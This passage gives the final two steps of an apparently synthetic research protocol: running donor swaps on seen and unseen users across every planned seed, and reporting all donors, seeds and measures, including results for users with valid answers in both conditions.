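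9. Run the swaps with random and content-matched donors on seen and unseen users, using every planned seed.
10. Report every planned donor, seed and measure, with results for all users and for those with valid answers in both conditions.
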